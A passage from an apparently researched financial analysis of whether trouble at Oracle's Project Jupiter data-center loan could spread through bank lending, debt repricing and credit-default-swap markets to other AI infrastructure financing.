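The example also starts with the customer, so it describes a shared cause rather than a failure that spreads from one project to another. Project Jupiter's troubles could reach Oracle's other sites through Oracle only if they seriously weakened the company, and delay costs alone probably couldn't do that. The loans and bonds for the New Mexico, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin sites come to about $70 billion, including the $38 billion package that banks were preparing in 2025. If all four sites were late and Oracle had to cover the interest on all of that debt, it would pay roughly $4.7 billion a year, or 13 percent of the cash it held in August.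 The lost revenue would hurt Oracle more, as would any doubts among the investors whose money it still needs.

Schmedders argues that a shared customer can do damage without missing a payment. If a few technology giants reduced their spending plans, investors might mark down apparently unrelated stocks, bonds and private loans at the same time, and lenders might then refuse to finance new projects or refinance old ones. Schmedders gives the example of Meta, which owns 20 percent of the Hyperion campus and 20 percent of another in El Paso, Texas. A financing vehicle called Sopaipilla raised roughly $12.5 billion of bonds for the El Paso campus. After S&P gave Meta a negative outlook, the bonds behind both campuses got one too. This did not require a problem at either campus, although a changed outlook is a warning and not a loss.

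The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, raised a related concern in its June 2026 annual report. It said that if the big cloud companies slowed their spending, "many borrowers across the supply chain could struggle to replace lost revenue" and pay their debts.

The BIS warning covers companies that long leases don't protect. If Oracle or Meta stopped ordering new data centers, it would still owe rent on the ones it had leased. A manufacturer that had borrowed to build a transformer factory would have no such guaranteed income, and neither would a developer that had bought land in the hope of finding a tenant. A spending cut would probably hurt these borrowers well before it hurt lenders that had financed a leased campus.

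### A lender that runs out of room

A bank that loses money on one project may be unable to lend to another, even a sound one. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and must hold at least $10 of capital for every $100 of loans. It has lent $20 billion to Project A, $20 billion to Project B and $60 billion to other borrowers, so it is at its limit. Project A then loses its tenant, and the bank expects to recover only $16 billion. The $4 billion loss reduces its capital to $6 billion, which is enough to support $60 billion of loans, but the bank still has $96 billion of loans.

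Project B is finished and its tenant pays on time, but its construction loan is due. The bank can't demand early repayment from most of its other borrowers, so it refuses to renew Project B's loan. If no other lender refinances the loan, the owners have to sell.

If buyers could get ordinary financing, the building would be worth $25 billion, enough to repay the bank and leave the owners $5 billion. But few buyers can borrow, and a hurried sale brings in only $18 billion. The owners lose their $5 billion and the bank loses another $2 billion, even though nothing had gone wrong with the project. The bank now has even less capital and may have to refuse the next borrower too.

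This happens only because the bank had no capital to spare. If it had started with $14 billion, it would have had $10 billion left after Project A's failure, which is enough for its remaining $96 billion of loans, and it could have renewed Project B's loan. Another bank or a bond investor could also have rescued Project B, as PIMCO and others did when they bought the Michigan bonds.

The largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of AI-related exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The total is less alarming than it sounds because it covers large technology companies and utilities as well as data center developers and private credit vehicles, and a loan to Microsoft is much less risky than a loan to an unfinished campus with a weak tenant. Still, the figure suggests that if one large bank wanted to reduce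 its AI lending, a borrower looking for a replacement would find that the other large banks already had plenty of AI exposure.

Banks can also reach their lending limits without losing any money, since most cap how much they lend to one company or industry. By mid-October, Mills (2026) described Wall Street as close to its limit on AI debt in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, a day after Hoffman wrote about lenders' growing fear.

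### Repricing of similar debt

Investors in data center debt rarely know much about the private contracts behind it, so bad news about one project affects what they will pay for the debt of others that look similar. According to Peck, the extra interest that investors demanded on other debt dependent on Oracle's rent rose sharply on the day of Oracle's notice, then partly fell back.

Some of this is learning. If the notice revealed that permits for on-site power plants take longer than lenders had assumed, other projects with such plants should pay more to borrow. The reaction becomes contagion when lenders also charge more for loans on a finished building that has electricity and a reliable tenant. In practice, learning and contagion are hard to tell apart, especially on the first day.

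Higher interest rates do not immediately harm a project whose debt has a fixed rate until 2045, like the one in Michigan. A project with a construction loan has to pay the new rate when it refinances, and its rent determines how high a rate it can afford. At Hyperion, the estimated cash available is 1.12 times the debt payments due. If a project had the same ratio after refinancing with a fifteen-year loan at 7 percent, its rent would cover the payments at rates up to about 8.85 percent. Lenders would object well before the rate got that high, because they want some cash left over after the payments.

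There is some evidence so far that when investors reprice one company's debt, other borrowers are little affected. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, wrote to two members of the European Parliament that large bond issues by cloud companies had raised those companies' own borrowing costs. She added that ECB analysis had found only small, temporary effects on the timing and pricing of similar corporate bonds, and no significant effect on government bond yields (Lagarde, 2026).

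This is encouraging, but the ECB's analysis mainly tests whether the market can absorb a large supply of new bonds, not what would happen after a major default. It also covers bonds from some of the richest companies in the world, and investors could easily be more wary of the debt of a half-built data center.

### When links absorb a loss and when they spread it

Economists have studied similar problems in networks of banks and used models to explain why connections can make a financial system both safer and more dangerous.

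Allen and Gale's *Financial Contagion* (2000) models four banks in different regions that hold deposits with one another. In this model, more connections make the system safer. If every bank has deposits with all the others, a bank that runs short of cash causes a small loss at each of them. If the banks form a ring, with each holding deposits at only one neighbor, a single neighbor bears the first loss. That neighbor may have to sell long-term assets at a loss, fail, and pass the damage on to the next bank.

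Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that the advantage of dense connections disappears when the shock is large enough. These connections work well while the system as a whole has enough spare resources to cover the loss. Beyond that point, they spread the loss to everyone, and a system whose parts are only weakly linked does better because some parts escape the loss.

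Loan syndication gives a simplified version of this result. Suppose ten lenders can each lose 5 before failing, and none has lent to the others.

| Total loss on the loan | One lender holds it all | Ten lenders share it equally |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | One fails | None fail |
| 60 | One fails | All ten fail |

When ten parties share losses equally, a loss of 20 means a manageable loss of 2 for each, but a loss of 60 means a loss of 6 for each, which is enough to make all ten fail.

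Project Jupiter alone is probably a small shock in this sense. If the roughly 20 banks had shared the $18 billion loan equally and recovered 60 percent of it, each would lose about $360 million, which would hurt but which a large bank could bear. A collapse in AI revenue would affect far more debt. Outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing is more than $1.1 trillion, according to 樊, and the private market is also large. A 40 percent loss on the public debt alone would be $440 billion. That is an extreme assumption, since large, profitable technology companies issued much of this debt, but it shows the difference in scale between the two cases.

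In the models, banks owe money directly to one another. Data center lenders mostly have claims on projects and tenants, so the models can't be used to estimate how large a loss the AI debt market could absorb. They do show that little damage from a series of small shocks is poor evidence that a large one would also do little.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, fits this pattern. In it, the Financial Policy Committee calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that its growth is deepening connections across the financial system, which makes stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another. The committee also says that recent spillovers across markets have been limited and that the UK financial system has been resilient. That is consistent with its warning, because connections that have absorbed the shocks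 of 2026 might still spread a bigger one.

In a "circular" deal, a supplier finances its own customer. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales without any new money from the AI company's customers. According to Lichtenberg, the ECB says such deals inflate the expected revenues of both companies. A lender might reasonably treat the chipmaker's sales and the AI company's growth as two separate signs of demand, even though both come partly from the same investment.

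"Opaque" deals could also help a failure spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) explains that commitments outside companies' balance sheets make it harder to judge whether the companies could meet all of them. A lender that can't tell which projects depend on a troubled tenant may refuse to lend to any of them. Better disclosure could therefore prevent some contagion even if it didn't reduce anyone's actual losses.

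According to Morningstar, the Bank of England also said that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could lead global investors to reduce their borrowing and sell other assets, including government bonds. Borrowers with no connection to AI could then pay more for loans.

### The case that the damage stays contained

The strongest reasons to expect a failure to be contained are that banks have plenty of capital and most of the debt isn't due soon. US banks report regulatory capital near record highs, according to 樊, so they look more like the bank with $14 billion in the earlier example than the one with $10 billion. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, writes in the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that euro area banks remain "strongly positioned to absorb shocks". He doesn't consider their exposure to a fall in AI-related assets material.

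The big cloud companies also have strong cash flows, except Oracle, which has been spending more cash than it generates. The others' leases and guarantees would protect many project lenders even in a fairly bad year for AI.

Another difference from 2008 is when the debt comes due. Lichtenberg compares today's off-balance-sheet commitments with Citigroup's structured investment vehicles, which held long-term assets outside the bank's balance sheet. The vehicles relied heavily on short-term borrowing, so they were in trouble as soon as nervous lenders stopped renewing it. In December 2007, Citigroup said it would take $49 billion of their assets back. Project Jupiter's banks, by contrast, were discussing a four-year loan, and the Michigan bonds run until 2045, so lenders can't demand that money back just because they have become nervous.

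Losses would therefore probably arrive over several years, as individual loans fell due. In the ECB's bad scenario, the AI debt would "gradually" appear on technology companies' balance sheets. Meanwhile, banks could cover some of the losses from their profits, and projects would have time to find new tenants. A sound project would be in danger mainly if its loan fell due while many lenders were short of capital.

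This is a good argument against a sudden banking crisis, but it is less convincing for investment funds and insurers. Vujčić warns that banks could face spillovers through their strong links with these institutions, even if their direct exposure is small. The Federal Reserve's report, as summarized by 樊, describes high leverage among life insurers. It also says that business development companies, a type of fund that lends mainly to smaller businesses, are still limiting withdrawals. Those limits prevent a rush to sell loans, but they show that some investors already want to leave.

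Even if no bank fails, developers with good sites and willing tenants could be unable to get the money to build. Banks can protect their capital by turning down new AI loans, and in Schmedders' scenario that alone is enough to cause a downturn.

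## Evidence of losses and tighter lending beyond one project

Project Jupiter's loan had lost value before the public knew about Oracle's notice. Around September 18, 2026, banks were quoting it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 高 in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, a Chinese news item based on a Financial Times report. The banks' attempt to sell parts of the loan had stalled, leaving them with more Oracle-linked debt than they had planned to keep.

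If those prices applied to the full $18 billion, the paper loss would be:

18 × (1 − 0.91) ≈ $1.6 billion
18 × (1 − 0.89) ≈ $2.0 billion

Split evenly among 20 banks, that is about $80 million to $100 million each. The borrower had not missed a payment, so it isn't a default, and a bank that holds the loan until the borrower repays it in full loses nothing. Banks normally record a loan they intend to keep at the amount owed, minus an allowance for expected losses. They usually have to count a fall in market price against profits only if they have set the loan aside for sale.

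A price of 90 also doesn't mean that buyers expected to lose 10 percent. They may have wanted a higher return than the banks had agreed to in 2025. At the 6.5 percent interest assumed earlier, someone who paid 90 and got 100 back after three years would earn about 10.6 percent a year. If buyers instead wanted no extra return for taking risk, a 10-cent discount would match a 25 percent chance of a default that cost lenders 40 percent of the loan. The discount probably reflects both some expected losses and a demand for higher returns.

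Oracle's notice may have contributed to the discount even though Bloomberg didn't report it until September 24. Loan agreements usually require a borrower to tell its lenders about serious problems, so some of the banks may have known about the notice before then. But by then there were also many public reasons for a low price, including the refused pipeline route and S&P's downgrade of Oracle.

### Prices on the day of the notice

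On September 10, Oracle told investors that the New Mexico campus was "definitely on track", according to Ehsan (2026) in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*. News of the notice two weeks later therefore surprised many of them.

Peck reports that the price of credit default swaps on Oracle, which pay out if the company defaults, rose that day. Oracle's shares were down 30 percent for the year, but most of that fall must have come earlier.

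Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar, compared with 90 for the Jupiter loan, but prices of long-term bonds react more strongly to changes in interest rates. A 29-year bond that pays 6 percent falls from 100 to about 78 if investors start to demand 8 percent, while a five-year bond at the same rate falls only to 92. The 77-cent price is therefore consistent with investors who expect Oracle to pay in full but want a higher return for waiting until 2055.

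The most informative movement was the jump, described earlier and partly reversed by the end of the day, in spreads on notes that finance other data centers with Oracle as tenant. (A spread is the extra interest investors demand compared with safe government debt.)

This comes closest to a direct test of whether trouble at one project spreads to others. The news was about one campus, but the notes depended on other campuses with their own permits and power supplies. The reaction also came within hours, before much else could happen. Later price movements are harder to interpret because several pieces of bad news came close together.

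The test suggests that the trouble spread, but that investors partly changed their minds within a day. Some of the remaining increase may have come from what investors learned about Oracle rather than from contagion. The notice showed that Oracle was willing to use a force majeure clause to postpone rent, and its other leases may contain similar clauses.

### The loans for Texas and Wisconsin

The banks had more money at stake in the $38 billion of loans for Oracle-leased sites in Texas and Wisconsin. By mid-October they had been unable to sell this debt for more than six months, according to SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026), an AI-generated digest of an article in Startup Fortune. The digest says JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi UFJ were trying to shift the risk of AI data center loans to others, and that lenders were reaching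 their limits on exposure to AI.

SnipVote is a weak source, but better reporting supports the main point. 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026), in Chinese, cites a November Financial Times report that the French bank Société Générale was trying to sell about $300 million of its loans to the same two sites, so at least one lender was still trying to reduce its share.

The stalled sales may also have limited lending to other projects. For example, if the Jupiter banks had planned to sell half of their $18 billion loan, $9 billion of their lending capacity would have remained tied up in the New Mexico project, even without a default.

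But the banks' reluctance began before Oracle's notice and wasn't limited to Oracle. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article from August 5, describes a plan by banks led by Morgan Stanley to sell $15 billion of junk-rated debt linked to a data center in Hubbard, Texas. Anthropic is the tenant and Google is backing the project. The banks wanted to refinance the loans in the bond market as soon as the developer had drawn them, because lenders were becoming less willing to hold AI debt themselves. Project Jupiter can't have caused all of the pressure on exposure limits. A simpler explanation is the large amount of AI debt the banks had already taken on.

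### The November loan sales

On November 5, Bloomberg reported that a bank was auctioning about a dozen data center loans worth roughly $500 million. It later identified the seller as the Dutch bank ING, which did not confirm the sale. Banks usually sell such loans quietly and one at a time. The package included a $25 million piece of the Jupiter loan, which Ehsan calls the first debt linked to Stargate to have its price tested in an open sale.

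The auction came just after Democrats won the midterm elections. The incoming governor of Texas had called for an immediate halt to data center construction, according to 樊. The Nasdaq-100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell more than 6 percent that day. Oracle's shares fell 6.9 percent, only slightly more than the index, so the loan sale was probably not the main reason.

星島日報 gives the prices that people familiar with the sales expected by November 18:

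| Loans | Date | Price per dollar | Paper loss on the full amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, $18 billion | About September 18 | 89 to 91 cents | $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion |
| Project Jupiter, $18 billion | November 18 | About 85 cents | About $2.7 billion |
| Texas and Wisconsin, $38 billion | November 18 | Above 90 cents | Less than $3.8 billion |

All three sites have the same tenant, so comparing their loan prices helps separate worries about Oracle from worries about New Mexico. The Texas and Wisconsin loans were above 90 cents on the dollar, so at least 5 cents of Jupiter's 15-cent discount, or a third, was specific to Jupiter. The exact split depends on the other loans' prices. If they were at 92 cents, for example, 8 cents of the discount would be common to all three sites, and the other 7 would reflect Jupiter's own problems, mainly its missing air permit.

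The notice may not have caused the shared part, because banks were struggling to sell the Texas and Wisconsin loans long before September and Oracle's credit had been weakening all year. The comparison also assumes that the loans have similar terms and repayment dates.

People familiar with the sales told the Financial Times that the banks were mainly managing their portfolios, not selling because the loans had gone bad. Prices above 90 for the Texas and Wisconsin loans make this believable, though sellers have an interest in giving that impression. The sales had been going on for months, and after the elections banks hurried to reduce their exposure by year-end because they feared tighter regulation of data centers. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank had also begun reviewing banks' data center loans, which gave lenders another reason to sell.

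Both sales were small. Société Générale's $300 million was less than 1 percent of the Texas and Wisconsin debt, and the $25 million piece of the Jupiter loan was about 0.14 percent of the total. A bank selling $5 billion at once would probably have to accept a much lower price. Bids for ING's loans were due on November 19, but the results don't appear to be public.

### Less borrowing, at higher interest rates

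Global AI-related debt issuance fell 80 percent, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited by Mills. Most of that drop must have come before Oracle's notice, because Bloomberg reported the notice with only four working days left in September.

Monthly totals are a poor guide to lenders' willingness to lend because a few huge deals dominate them. Oracle alone sold $25 billion of bonds in February, more than all AI borrowers combined raised in September. JPMorgan expects bond and loan investors to provide about $2.45 trillion for data centers over five years, or about $41 billion a month on average. Borrowing was well below that pace in September and far above it in June.

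Borrowers may also have had fewer projects ready to finance. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the research firm Bernstein estimated in October that only about 35 percent of the planned US data center pipeline was credible. A developer without a site, a permit or a power supply has little reason to sell bonds yet.

Rising bond yields suggest that borrowing fell because lenders had become more reluctant. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that the highest-rated data center bonds yielded less than 5 percent at the start of 2026 and nearly 7 percent by mid-November. If borrowers had simply wanted less money, lenders would have had to compete for the remaining deals, and yields should have fallen. Part of the increase, however, may have come from a general rise in interest rates.

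Rent that would cover payments on $10 billion of fifteen-year debt at 5 percent interest would cover payments on only about $8.8 billion at 7 percent. Blakeley adds that bank analysts expect bond sales to become much harder as yields approach 8 percent.

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit, according to Mills. A data center executive told the Financial Times that it was "much harder today to finance a data centre". The heads of a large credit fund warned in an October letter, reported by Bloomberg, that the technology industry might be too complacent about its access to debt.

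Hoffman also wrote about the supply of money in her October article. By November 2, Ma (2026) was asking in Fortune whether the world had enough capital for everyone's AI plans (*The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*). These articles are useful evidence of lenders' mood, but they can lag behind the market. AI debt issuance had already fallen sharply by the time Hoffman wrote about lenders' fear.

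The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted article that cites Reuters, reports that banks were tightening loan terms in November even when big cloud companies guaranteed repayment. If so, concern about weak tenants can't be the whole explanation, because a guarantee from a rich company should remove most of that concern. The banks may also have reached their exposure limits or lost confidence that they could sell the loans later.

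### Companies with weaker credit than Oracle

Outside Oracle's projects, distress was clearest among neoclouds, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI computing. In mid-October, CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week, and the yield on one of its bonds rose above 15 percent. Bond investors were pricing in a more than 60 percent chance that it would default, according to a New York Times report cited by Parekh. CoreWeave's chief executive called the price movements irrational, and the shares recovered somewhat after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company. They then fell almost 10 percent on November 5.

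CoreWeave, like Oracle, has leases of fifteen years or more and much shorter customer contracts. It also had $72 billion of liabilities for 51 data centers and no large, older business to support them. Investors had good reasons to worry about CoreWeave unrelated to Project Jupiter in New Mexico, so its troubles are better evidence of a shared weakness than of contagion from that project.

Companies that needed new shareholders also struggled. SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by SoftBank, paused its stock market listing. It had $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, but it needed $174 billion of capital to earn that revenue and had not completed a single data center. The AI cloud company Firmus also shelved a listing at a valuation of more than $30 billion.

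Hoffman's warning fits a deal by Nscale, a British neocloud, better than it fits Project Jupiter. Nscale's $45 billion contract with Anthropic allows Anthropic to leave if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule, so Nscale could lose the customer whose payments were supposed to support the project. Oracle reportedly can't end its lease at Jupiter, so a delay there postpones income without removing the tenant. In August, Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running, compared with nearly 500,000 planned.

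Nscale also relies on two customers, Microsoft and Anthropic, for about 85 percent of its contracts. In October, The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had withdrawn as the main customer for Nscale's first UK data center, where the grid isn't expected to supply power until the 2030s. Nscale said its relationship with Microsoft hadn't changed. Anthropic had not left the West Virginia deal, so this reliance on two customers remains a risk rather than a loss.

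### The rising price of insuring Oracle's debt

At a swap price of 100 basis points, or 1 percent, insuring $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year. The price of five-year swaps on Oracle's debt reached a record high in mid-July, the week after S&P's downgrade, according to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. It had risen by about 80 percent by November 25, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026), and was higher still on December 4, according to the same outlet's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026).

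To turn these prices into a chance of default, analysts usually assume that lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar. Then, approximately:

chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−5 × swap price ÷ 0.6)

| Date in 2026 | Swap price (basis points) | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | 198.23 | $198,000 | 15% |
| November 25 | 356 | $356,000 | 26% |
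| December 4 | 384.87 | $385,000 | 27% |

SnipVote gave a price of 151 in October. That figure is probably old, because it is well below July's record and SnipVote itself described prices as rising.

The implied chances are almost certainly higher than the real ones, because sellers of swaps want a profit for taking the risk and many buyers are banks with a particular need for protection. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that banks involved in Oracle-linked construction loans were buying swaps on Oracle to protect themselves. About $9.2 billion of these swaps were traded in the ten weeks to December 5, 2025, more than 22 times as much as in the same period a year earlier.

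Banks that can't sell their Oracle-linked loans may hedge by buying more swaps, which pushes up swap prices. Other investors then see Oracle as riskier and offer less for the loans, which could lead banks to hedge even more. One project's trouble could affect another this way, although nobody seems to have measured how much of the rise in swap prices it explains.

The December record had a different immediate cause. Reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent sent Oracle's shares down 7.8 percent in a day, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters story. The swap price rose about 21 basis points, and the yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds reached 8.47 percent.

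This is strong evidence that investors worry about the customer behind Oracle's leases. The news made Oracle's promise to pay rent look less certain at all of its data centers, even though it wasn't about any of them. OpenAI also had little room for a revenue shortfall. In July it had projected spending $278 billion more cash than it brought in from 2026 through 2030, even if its yearly revenue rose from $36 billion to $350 billion, according to the Financial Times report cited by 高. Lower revenue would leave investors with a larger gap to fill.

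Oracle's bond yield also suggests that refinancing could be expensive. The earlier example of an $18 billion construction loan assumed that new lenders would charge 8.5 percent instead of 7 percent, which left the owners $1.6 billion short. Investors now demand very close to 8.5 percent from Oracle itself. Long-term debt secured on a finished building might be cheaper, but lenders to a project that depends on Oracle's rent will probably consider Oracle's own borrowing rate.

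### Deals that still found money

Lenders kept financing data centers. *Blue Owl Acquires Northern Virginia Data Center for $780M* (Cornfield, November 17, 2026) reported that Citibank and Wells Fargo had lent $513 million for Blue Owl's purchase of a 54-megawatt data center. Blue Owl owns the developer of Project Jupiter, so Blue Owl should have had trouble getting this loan if the notice had deterred banks from lending to everyone involved.

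The terms were much safer for the banks than those of Project Jupiter in New Mexico. The banks lent about 66 percent of the purchase price, while debt made up about 86 percent of Jupiter's known funding, and their loan was less than 3 percent of the size of Jupiter's debt. The deal shows that two large banks were still willing to finance a moderately sized data center with plenty of equity. It is weaker evidence that banks would finance an unfinished campus that needs $18 billion.

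Oracle could also still raise money. On November 3, six weeks after news of the notice, it priced $20 billion of new shares and notes. Selling shares at a low price is expensive for existing shareholders, but it helps lenders because it brings in cash without adding debt.

Investor confidence in Oracle has also recovered before. Its debt had traded like junk bonds for weeks before its $25 billion bond sale on February 2, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). Oracle announced that it would also raise about $25 billion of equity that year. Investors responded with record demand for the bonds, and both its bonds and its shares rose. Confidence could return, although Oracle's credit rating is now lower and its borrowing costs are much higher than they were then.

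Some of the AI companies whose spending supports the data centers were also doing well. According to Mills, Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, and it brought in more cash than it spent. This gave landlords and lenders that depend on Anthropic some reason for confidence, while those that depend on OpenAI were becoming more worried. Parekh expects AI data center construction to continue, but more slowly and with more careful financing.

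### Whether lenders or insurers have lost money

As of December 5, 2026, no lender appears to have publicly reported a default or write-down on the Jupiter, Texas or Wisconsin loans. Ehsan noted in November that no party had described any of the loans in ING's auction as impaired. A loan is impaired when the bank no longer expects to collect everything it is owed.

A bank that sells a loan below face value takes a loss, even if the borrower later repays every dollar. If ING sold its $25 million piece of the Jupiter loan at 85 cents on the dollar, it would lose $3.75 million, before any fees it had earned or protection it had bought. Société Générale would lose less than $30 million if it sold its $300 million of loans for more than 90 cents. Such losses would be trivial for either bank. Investors who have sold Oracle's 2055 bonds at 77 cents may have lost a much larger share of their money.

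There is also no public report of an insurance claim arising from Oracle's notice, which is unsurprising because the delay involves no physical damage and nobody has reported a missed payment. Insurers that own data center bonds may have paper losses because yields have risen. Those losses could become real if the insurers had to sell, but a life insurer that can hold the bonds to maturity would get its money back unless the borrower defaulted.
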